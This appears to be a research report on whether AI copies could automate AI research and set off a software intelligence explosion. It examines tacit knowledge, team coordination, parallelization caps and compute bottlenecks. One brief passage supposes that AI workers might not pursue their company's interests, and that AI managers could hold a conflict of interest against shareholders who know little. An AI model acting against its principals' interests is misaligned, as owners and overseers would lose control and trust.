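Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a version of the argument based on practice rather than conversations among experts. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that a data center full of AI researchers could then quickly learn to do everything else, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company. He argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that for most jobs the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. For example, training taught one model to write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but not to play it well.

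Reed considers several ways around this. An AI might learn from far fewer examples, but that doesn't help if there are none. It might practice in simulations, but then the company has to know whether success there means success in the world. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on one well-known benchmark. He also argues, following Hayek, that some of the necessary data do not exist until customers respond to a real product. AI researchers might instead invent a method for learning on the job, but they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good method from a bad one.

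Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and calls part of his argument a guess. The argument is most convincing for fields such as drug development, where the results that matter come from patients. It applies much less to AI research, because an AI company can let its copies practice on its own code and experiments. The copies could therefore become excellent at improving AI software but remain beginners at making mirrors or medicines.

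### What copying one member leaves out

The argument against relying on copies comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- Some of what a research organization can do depends on knowledge that no single member has, such as who knows what and how the members work together.
- An AI copy starts with what its model learned in training and what its operator gives it to read, and these leave out much of that knowledge.
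- Further copies start with the same knowledge as the first.
- Therefore, many copies of one excellent researcher do not have the organization's know-how when they start work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to the start. Using it to argue against a fast takeoff also requires showing that the copies would be slow to build their own know-how.

A critic could argue that knowledge never belongs to a group, and that what a group knows is only what each member knows about the job and about the other members. Foss (2002), in *Bounded Rationality and Tacit Knowledge in the Organizational Capabilities Approach*, argues that Nelson and Winter never identify how the behavior of individuals adds up to a routine, and that later writers, including Kogut and Zander, inherited this gap. If the critic is right, copying one star researcher would still leave out most of a team's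 knowledge, but copying every member would not. A company could copy a whole team if its members were AI workers it had already trained.

The premise about training and reading material is easier to attack because companies can change what they record. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest that AI tools could collect failures from laboratory notebooks. In Noahpinion, Smith imagines factories that use smart glasses, gloves and sensors to capture tricks that workers use without noticing. People can also put more into words than they usually do. Nelson and Winter mention emergencies in which a person without a pilot's skills landed a small plane by following instructions over the radio.

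Collins and Thorne don't see speech as a permanent obstacle either, since they can imagine a model joining a scientific community and learning from its conversations, as Collins did. They add that Collins still lacked a physicist's general training, and that a model would need similarly structured experience. They also worry about models that learn from any conversation they happen to hear, without the boundaries that expert groups maintain.

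The evidence therefore points to a period of learning rather than a permanent barrier. Physicists did eventually explain why the laser needed a short lead. Collins and Thorne reply that new tacit knowledge keeps appearing as science advances, so the written record is always behind. That is a lasting disadvantage for copies that only read. But if copies run the experiments themselves, they will find out which arrangement works and so gain the newest unwritten knowledge directly.

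How long the copies take to learn depends mostly on how much of the learning requires experiments or responses from customers. A company could shorten this time by keeping its existing staff while the copies learn, since experienced researchers can often correct a mistake even when they can't state the rule behind the correction.

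## The view that AI workers can copy and pool what an organization knows

Know-how stays inside human organizations partly because a company can't copy its best engineer, so each newcomer has to spend months or years learning what that engineer knows. Employees also retire, leave for competitors and sometimes keep useful things to themselves, and nobody has time to read everything their company has written. Some forecasters accept that organizations have their own know-how but expect it to spread much more easily once the workers are AI.

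### Copying workers who already know the job

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about a world of brain emulations, or "ems." An em is a computer model of one person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Hanson points out that an employer could train one em to do a job and then copy it a million times. Every copy would have whatever the original learned in training, including skills it could not describe.

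What the copies know depends on when the employer makes them. A million copies of an experienced employee all have that employee's share of the organization's know-how, which copies made when the employee was new would lack.

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) applies the idea to AI models and extends it to teams. He imagines Google running a million AI equivalents of its most celebrated engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact." A company could also copy a small team that had worked well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, and give each copy a different project.

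A copied team would keep its working relationships. The members would already know what the others are good at, which is the kind of know-how that Kogut and Zander thought a firm could not get by hiring. But the team's relationships with outsiders would not multiply in the same way. If a company made a hundred copies of a team that relied on one human specialist, all hundred would need that specialist's time.

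Patel borrows a puzzle from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. Patel concludes that AI firms, unlike human ones, could reproduce their culture and institutional knowledge. He is writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

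### Pooling what the copies learn

Copying an AI worker spreads only what it knew when it was copied. Once a thousand copies of a team start on different projects, each learns things the others don't know, and the company again faces the problem Hayek described, that useful knowledge is scattered among many individuals.

Patel proposes a central AI that he calls mega-Sundar, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human chief executive relies on filtered reports. Mega-Sundar would instead send out specialized copies of itself and absorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision, much as Tesla's driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers. Patel suggests that the copies could share what they learn as written summaries, as internal representations (the numbers a model computes while it works), or as direct changes to the central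 model's weights.

AI agents already write summaries for one another, but a summary leaves out whatever its writer didn't notice or didn't think worth including. Copies of one model could in principle exchange internal representations instead, because they encode information the same way. Patel expects this to end nearly all miscommunication. In a footnote, however, he wonders whether AIs might do better to keep communicating in tokens, since having to compress an idea can turn it into a useful insight.

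Changing the weights is the most ambitious of Patel's suggestions. In the experiment Liu reported in November 2026, a model improved by editing its own weights, but it did not have to combine lessons from thousands of copies doing different work. Combining those lessons would probably be harder, because one copy's change could undo another's.

Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 10 for better coordination, which is one of several possible gains in learning efficiency, along with better training data and better learning algorithms. Together, these gains put the limits of software 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the human brain. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because they may have counted some gains twice. Coordination contributes at most one order of magnitude. The estimate is about what AI could eventually reach, so it does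 not mean that a company would work 3 to 10 times better as soon as it replaced its staff with copies.

### What today's models can do

Several of the advantages Patel describes already exist in limited form. Others depend on continual learning, which most models still lacked in late 2026.

| Expected advantage | What today's models can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A copy keeps the original's tacit knowledge | Copies share everything in the weights, and an operator can start them with the same context | A way to learn on the job for months and keep the results |
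| Copies do not quit or retire | A company can run the same model for as long as it has access to it | A way to hand on what the model learned at work to its successor |
| Copies do not hoard information | Copies have no careers to protect, but they share only what they write down or send | A reliable sense of what other copies need to know |
| Copies can read every record | Copies can search a large archive but can hold only part of it in context | Better memory, and complete records |
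| Copies can pool what they learn | Copies can share notes and files, and developers can train a later model on them | A dependable way to combine many copies' lessons in the weights |

Patel's idea of copying an experienced worker already works on a small scale, because an operator can start many copies from one copy's saved context. But that experience has to fit in a context window, so it is closer to a few weeks of reading than to ten years in a laboratory.

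Copies can also keep notes of what they learn, but notes don't fully replace experience. An engineer who has debugged a system for years often has a sense of where a new fault lies. If a copy developed a similar sense over a long session, it could list the faults it had found, but the next copy would have to rebuild that sense from the list.

AI workers also leave, in a sense, because developers regularly replace their models. A new model does not inherit changes that a company made to the old one's weights. If the company kept its notes and training examples, it can give the new model those notes or train it on those examples, so the company loses much less than when a person retires.

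Patel argues that hoarding and office politics would disappear because the AI workers would all pursue the company's interests. This assumes their developers have succeeded in making them do so. Patel still expects a conflict of interest between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

### An AI that can learn any job

Some AI researchers expect a future AI design to make an organization's records less important. They point out that billions of people with much the same kind of brain learn to run restaurants, design products and operate remote-controlled robots, and nobody has to redesign the brain for each job. An AI that learned as flexibly could join a company and work out the job by trying things and asking questions, and the company could then copy it.

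Language models usually need more preparation. To get one to run a restaurant, developers might train it on emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in. This can be slow and expensive, and it is impossible if nobody has the data.

Other researchers doubt that this difference will matter much. If AI can do the preparation itself, quickly and cheaply, the result is still an AI that can do the job. A company can also justify spending far more on training an AI than on training an employee, because every copy benefits. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much time and data each new job would require, which nobody yet knows for most research jobs. Even a very flexible AI would need somebody to answer its questions or a chance to run the experiments.

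### Passing on the habits of the best workers

Customer support provides the most direct evidence that AI can pick up tacit knowledge from some workers and spread it to others. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support staff who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. An AI firm had trained a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on past chats labeled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those by the best performers. The tool suggested replies, which the staff could use, edit or ignore.

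The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who did not yet. The tool raised problems resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth of staff improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

New staff also learned faster with the tool. Those who had it from the start reached about 2.5 resolved chats an hour in two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. We would expect this if the model had learned the best workers' habits, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution, and passed them on to people who lacked them.

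The staff kept some of what they had learned from the tool. When technical faults shut it off, people who had closely followed its suggestions still finished chats faster than they had before they used it, while people who had mostly ignored its suggestions did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the writing of low-skilled and high-skilled staff became more alike, though they call this evidence only suggestive because the topics of the chats may have changed too.

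The model learned these habits without anyone writing them as rules, which counts against the idea that tacit knowledge can pass only through personal contact. But conditions were unusually good, because the company had a record of every chat, could tell whether it had gone well, and had a fairly stable product. Staff also worked individually, so the study could not show whether AI can acquire knowledge of how a team works together.

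The tool also depended on training data from similar problems, and it made no suggestion when it had too little. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Research laboratories spend much of their time on problems that nobody has seen before, and they may not learn for years whether a decision was right.

Pooling could also reduce the supply of new know-how. The best performers supplied many of the training examples, but over time they too followed the tool's suggestions more often, which slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop working out their own answers, later models will have fewer new ones to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not see the tool get worse during their study, but they raise this as a long-term concern.

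### Unwritten knowledge of a code base

Software is a harder test because programmers build up knowledge of a particular project over years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

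The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that developers relied on undocumented knowledge of the code base, which the AI tools therefore lacked. This probably explains only part of the slowdown, but it is notable because the AI had access to all the code. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines, or about 11 million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line, which is far more than most leading models could hold in context at once. Even a model that had read every line might not know why a strange-looking one was necessary.

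METR did not find this slowdown in a second experiment, which it began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

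Epoch AI also studied the code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that several AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

AI tools have therefore become much more useful on large code bases, but we can't tell from these results whether the tools have learned the unwritten knowledge or have become good enough to save time without it. In both METR experiments, a developer who knew the project chose the tasks, guided the AI and corrected its mistakes. Neither experiment tested what would happen if a company replaced that developer too, so we don't know how much of the work depended on that person.

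### What OpenAI had to write down

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to put everything its agents needed into one place. Starting in August 2025, three engineers, later seven, built a software product with Codex writing all the code. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of users inside the company. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

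Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear descriptions of what the team wanted. They could use only the information they could find while working. If the engineers had settled a design question in a chat thread, the decision was as unknown to the agents as it would be to an employee who joined three months later. The team therefore kept moving decisions from documents, conversations and people's heads into the repository.

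Writing everything in one long instruction file did not work. The file left less room in the context for the task and soon went out of date, and the agents could not tell which rules still applied. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that listed where to find design documents, current and completed plans, logs of decisions and a list of known weaknesses. Automated checks tested whether these records were in order, and one agent regularly searched for outdated documents and proposed corrections.

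The engineers also turned some of their taste into rules. When a reviewer objected to something or a user found a bug, the engineers updated the documentation or added an automatic check. Each check applied to every later change by every agent, so the team had to make each correction only once. This is close to what Patel has in mind, and it worked without any change to the model's weights.

Bad practices spread just as easily. Codex imitated whatever patterns it found in the code, including poor ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team later wrote down a set of principles and had agents find and fix violations.

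The project shows that agents can absorb a lot of know-how if people put it where agents can find it. This took a lot of work, and creating the right environment for the agents became the engineers' main job. Lopopolo warns that the results may not carry over to projects without a similar investment, and says the team does not yet know how well such code stays coherent over years. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that such systems can make only some of a developer's experience explicit, and that people should focus on where their judgment matters most.

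Unlike most organizations, OpenAI's team also started with an empty repository, so it could record each decision while the people who made it were still there. The projects in METR's first trial averaged 710 contributors and 20,000 recorded changes. Documenting one of them as thoroughly would require reconstructing the reasons for years of decisions, and some of the people who knew those reasons would have left.

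### What copying cannot reach

Copying AI workers does not recover knowledge that nobody recorded or remembers. AI workers may infer some of it from old code or products, but they have to rediscover the rest. A company that plans to replace its researchers therefore has good reason to start recording their discussions, failed experiments and corrections well before they leave.

Patel accepts that data would stay scarce even if skilled labour became almost free. In his example, General Motors could copy the skills of Tesla's engineers but still wouldn't have the millions of hours of driving that trained Tesla's software. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's private record of what failed would become more valuable as researchers became cheaper, because every rival could hire equally able copies.

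Some useful knowledge reaches an organization only because people trust one another. A supplier may warn an engineer about a problem with a new part because the two have dealt fairly with each other for ten years. A scientist may tell a friend about an embarrassing failure but never put it in an email. An AI copy could read everything the engineer ever wrote to the supplier and still not get the next warning, because the supplier might not trust the copy.

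AI can learn some of the behavior that earns people's confidence. In the customer-support study, customers asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often after staff began using the tool. But the customers were strangers seeking help with software, and they risked little by trusting the person who answered.

A company whose researchers are all copies of one model might need less trust internally, and most AI research takes place inside the company. It would still need trust when dealing with chipmakers, outside scientists or regulators. The copies could earn that trust by being reliable over time, but they would share a reputation, so if one broke a confidence, outsiders would have a reason to doubt all the others. A human employee who did the same would mainly damage trust in that employee.

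## The view that dividing and testing the work sets the limit

Even if every copy started with all the old staff's knowledge, the copies would still have to divide up the research, wait for experiments to finish and combine the results. Some economists and AI researchers think these steps, more than missing know-how, limit what a company can gain from extra copies.

### A cap on useful researchers

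In standard growth models, some effort is wasted when many researchers work at once, but each doubling of their number still speeds up progress by the same proportion. With λ at 0.6, and leaving experiment compute aside, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast whether a company goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 or from one billion to two billion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find this implausible because even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, as they would have to wait for their experiments.

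Trammell makes the same objection using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the number of engineers the factory can usefully employ depends on their tools.

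In Trammell's model, useful research input is limited by the scarcer of raw research input and parallelization technology, which is the means of dividing and combining the work. This caps how many researchers can help at any moment, and better tools raise the cap. He thinks tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more. AI could reverse this, because the number of copies can grow much faster than a human staff.

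*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes what looks like such a cap in a system that ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. The agents wrote programs for GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, and took turns testing the programs. About five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved one while it was still preparing its test. More agents would probably have lengthened the queue. After engineers shortened the preparation and moved much of it outside the reserved time, the system tested 3.6 times as many programs an hour on the same GPUs, though other improvements contributed to that gain. The engineers did not vary the number of agents to find the cap directly.

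### When extra copies stop helping

A hypothetical company starts with 1,000 AI copies and tools that let up to 8,000 work usefully. The number of copies doubles every three months, and the number that can work usefully doubles every six.

| Month | Copies | Cap | Copies that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 12 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| 18 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
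| 24 | 256,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 256,000 | 256,000 |

For 18 months the cap makes no difference. After that, useful input doubles every six months instead of every three, and by month 30 three quarters of the copies are surplus. The company could assign them to improve its coordination tools, but Trammell points out that this is a research problem with the same constraints as any other. In practice the slowdown would probably be more gradual, with each extra copy helping less as the company neared the cap.

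The doubling times in this example are fixed. In a real feedback loop, better AI software would supply more copies and could also help build better tools, so both rates could change. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as research input, the standard models still hold.
- If the cap rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
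- If the cap rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a result similar to the last of these, but assumes instead that each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time. Under that assumption, growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, then settles at a fast but steady rate.

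Davidson and Houlden compare how fast software has improved with the effort that went into it, and use this to estimate whether progress will accelerate. According to Trammell, a low estimate still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but a high estimate no longer shows that an explosion will happen. Forecasters also need to know how quickly the cap rises, which almost nobody has studied.

### Steps that have to happen in order

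One reason for a cap is that some steps of research cannot begin until others finish. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. If p is the share of the work that workers can divide among themselves, and N is the number of workers, then:

- Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that must be done in sequence. Thirty copies could finish in 13 days (10 + 90/30), which is 7.7 times as fast. A thousand copies would need just over 10 days, which is 9.9 times as fast, and no number of copies could finish in less than 10.

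An exponent of 0.6 also gives 7.7 for 30 copies, but it gives 63 for 1,000. A company that has tried only 30 copies could not tell from the result which formula to use for 1,000. Experience with small teams may therefore be a poor way to predict how very large ones will perform.

Amdahl's law applies when everyone works on the same project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which applies when people use extra processors to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the same one sooner. A laboratory with 1,000 copies could likewise run 33 projects with about 30 copies each. This would help a great deal if it had that many worthwhile projects that did not depend on one another's results.

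Trammell notes that a single AI experiment, such as a training run, also includes computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them requires better technology, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some mathematical reasoning and physical simulation also has steps that must run in order.

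A company also could not avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can be only 0 or 1. Such a model has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and a device that stored them all would be so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

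### Dividing up the thinking

A million AI researchers would also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and fit those results together. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes how this went wrong among only four agents rewriting a software library in a low-level programming language. They could see one another's notes and finished attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features from equivalent starting points. The first time, neither could yet see the other's attempt. The second time, one agent had announced its plan in the shared notes, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note. As a remedy, the paper proposes an adviser that assigns each agent's work.

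Kogut and Zander considered the ability to organize a research team part of a firm's know-how. A laboratory that has organized research for years may have better habits than a large group of new AI copies, but those habits suit at most a few thousand people.

Trammell concedes that, because copies need no onboarding, the change from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. If that gain raised the starting cap in the example from 8,000 copies to 64,000, the number of copies would reach the cap after 36 months instead of 18. There would be about 4 million copies by then.

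If the company's AI had gone far beyond human ability by then, the cap would hardly have mattered to the takeoff. Trammell also accepts that copies could speed up research without growing in number, by becoming smarter or more varied in how they think. His argument gives more reason to doubt that progress would accelerate indefinitely than to doubt a large speed-up at the start.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

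Trammell's cap would exist even if a company had all the chips it wanted. In a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips is fixed, so experiment compute may run short before the company reaches that cap. How much this shortage matters depends on how well extra research labour can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can keep progressing by adding labour alone. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and progress from adding labour alone eventually reaches a limit.

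Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated a σ of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, as we would expect if compute can replace labour.

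But researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the company's best, and such experiments take more computing as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

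The two estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were substituting compute for labour if compute was getting cheaper, but that they could not do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. Their first estimate is fragile too, since it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently.

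In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, broadly defined. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors, who call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

A σ slightly below 1 would still leave room for very fast progress. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates the ceiling for a company with fixed compute and unlimited AI labour, assuming that the two matter equally. Converted to σ, his results are:

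| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no maximum |

Sceptics point to US manufacturing, where one study estimated σ at 0.7. The same value in AI research would limit progress to five or six times its current speed. A value of 0.89, the lower version of Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, would raise the limit to around 300 times.

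Compute can also keep progress from accelerating, even if it sets no maximum. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI companies' research money goes to compute, which would leave labour with a third of the weight. Davidson and Houlden give labour half. If they used a third and kept their other central values, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, too low for a software intelligence explosion.

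### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews behind the range of 2 to 20 that Davidson and Houlden used. In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario with 30 fast copies of each employee. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said that tasks were already waiting for compute. But the five researchers gave very different estimates.

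| Researcher | Overall progress | Gain from smaller experiments | Gain from allocating staff and chips better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 30 in 10 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than from fixing every bug | About the same as from fixing every bug |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 | "massively speeds things up" | Little |
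| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 15% to 20% | 5% |

Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up that would later shrink to about threefold, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. They also disagreed about organization. One interviewee thought AI workers could remove communication problems that slow human companies, although most progress probably came from exceptional experiments that companies were running anyway. Another comment was that extra researchers might only make work for one another, such as code reviews.

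Forethought found these five people through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. In the scenario, compute also kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate chips. The answers may therefore be too optimistic for a company with fixed hardware.

### Ways around a shortage of compute

Copies could get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully. The interviewees suggested that copies could catch subtle mistakes before a run, watch each experiment constantly and stop the unpromising ones early. One imagined a research log that recorded why the company had run each experiment and what it had learned. A company that already had such a log would waste less compute repeating old failures, so its institutional knowledge would be most useful when chips were scarce.

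Researchers also routinely test ideas on smaller models, but some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee, for example, doubted that training on human feedback would improve GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Copies would have to learn which results from small models hold for large ones, and they might need some large experiments to do so.

Some research needs little compute. For example, copies could write better prompts, improve the software that lets a model use tools, fine-tune specialized models or produce training data. Davidson argues that a company needs only one of these methods to work, and would choose whichever made the best use of abundant labour. This is a good reason to expect large gains at first, but nobody knows how much these methods can achieve before a company needs a better underlying model.

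Davidson also replies that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Sceptics may answer that only near-frontier experiments count, but Davidson says the number of those that the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing the improvement of algorithms.

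He also distrusts estimates of σ from other industries. These usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They cover the effect of adding workers but not of making workers smarter or faster. They also tend to be higher when measured over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs, and fast copies might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

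Davidson estimates from these arguments that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value would make little difference early on, but by his formula the difference is already noticeable with a thousand times the labour, which would make progress about 10 times as fast at the low end of that range and 32 times as fast at the high end. With 100,000 times the labour, progress would be about 20 times as fast at the low end and 316 times as fast at the high end. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software intelligence explosion, in which effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

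AI workers could also earn money to buy chips, as one interviewee expected, but the explosion would then no longer be software-only. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of feedback between research and the wider economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity (explosive growth) within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

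### Measuring the cap

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Without a fixed period, researchers could mistake the problem getting harder for agents getting in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much the tools raise the limit on progress from adding agents. Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. People could have found these improvements at the same time if each works without the others, but probably had to find them one after another if they work only in combination.

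By late 2026, researchers had run experiments similar to the one with growing groups of agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 100 agents 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up GPU programs and writing formal proofs. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a single team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than the team of 100.

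The way the agents were organized changed how many agents could help, as Trammell's model predicts. But Wang and colleagues could keep the best team's result because a program scored every attempt, and many research questions have no such score.

Other tests involved fewer agents. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, though they did better on three other tasks. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to results from one to eight agents working for up to 72 hours and found diminishing returns. The forecasts involve thousands of copies, far more than either experiment tested.

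Measuring how much compute limits research may be harder. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, but few organizations could afford to test the results on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies vary both labour and compute at random, using AI agents in place of people to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

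## What happens to know-how when people leave or production moves

No AI company has yet replaced its whole research staff with copies, so the evidence in this section comes from human organizations. Manufacturers have laid off experienced workers and trained new ones, laboratories have tried to reproduce one another's equipment, and chipmakers have moved their processes to new plants abroad. Economists and sociologists have studied what happened to the know-how in several of these cases. The loss ranged from almost nothing to enough to delay a nuclear warhead by a year.

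### Learning curves and an airliner

A factory usually needs less labour for each product as it makes more of them. In 1936 T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists write this learning curve as:

- Labour for a plane: L = A × E^θ

A is the labour that the first plane takes. E is experience, the number of planes the factory has built, including this one. The exponent θ is a negative number that sets how fast the factory learns. For a 20% curve it is about −0.32, because 2^−0.32 ≈ 0.8. If the first plane takes 1,000,000 hours, the second takes 800,000, the fourth 640,000 and the hundredth about 230,000.

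The formula assumes that a factory never loses experience. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this assumption on the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984. Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for almost all 250 planes. Hours fell to 226,000 for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had taken. They then rose again, peaking with the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

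An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes well but cannot explain the rise. Benkard therefore let experience fade over time:

- Experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

He estimated δ at 0.96, which means Lockheed lost 4% of its experience every month. After a year without production, it would have had 61% left. With his estimate of −0.63 for θ, the next plane would then have taken about 36% more labour. Adding δ to the model accounted for more than three quarters of the variation that the ordinary curve left unexplained.

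Other explanations did not fit as well. Lockheed was building few planes when workers went on strike in late 1977. Hours per plane peaked when output was high, whereas keeping idle workers on the payroll should have made them peak when output was low.

When experience fades, recent output matters more than the total. A factory that steadily builds two planes a month eventually has experience equivalent to 50 planes, because at that level it loses as much experience each month as it gains. If it slows to one plane every two months, its experience falls towards 12.5 planes, and the labour needed for each plane rises to about 2.4 times what it was. Lockheed's output varied more than this, from 4 to 42 planes a year.

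Benkard thinks workers hold most of the know-how in aircraft production. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them. Many of those who stayed changed jobs, because the union contract gave senior workers a claim on vacancies. A single opening could move as many as ten people, each of whom then had to learn a new job. Lockheed probably lost some experience through these moves, though the data cannot separate this loss from the effects of departures or of workers forgetting tasks they seldom repeated.

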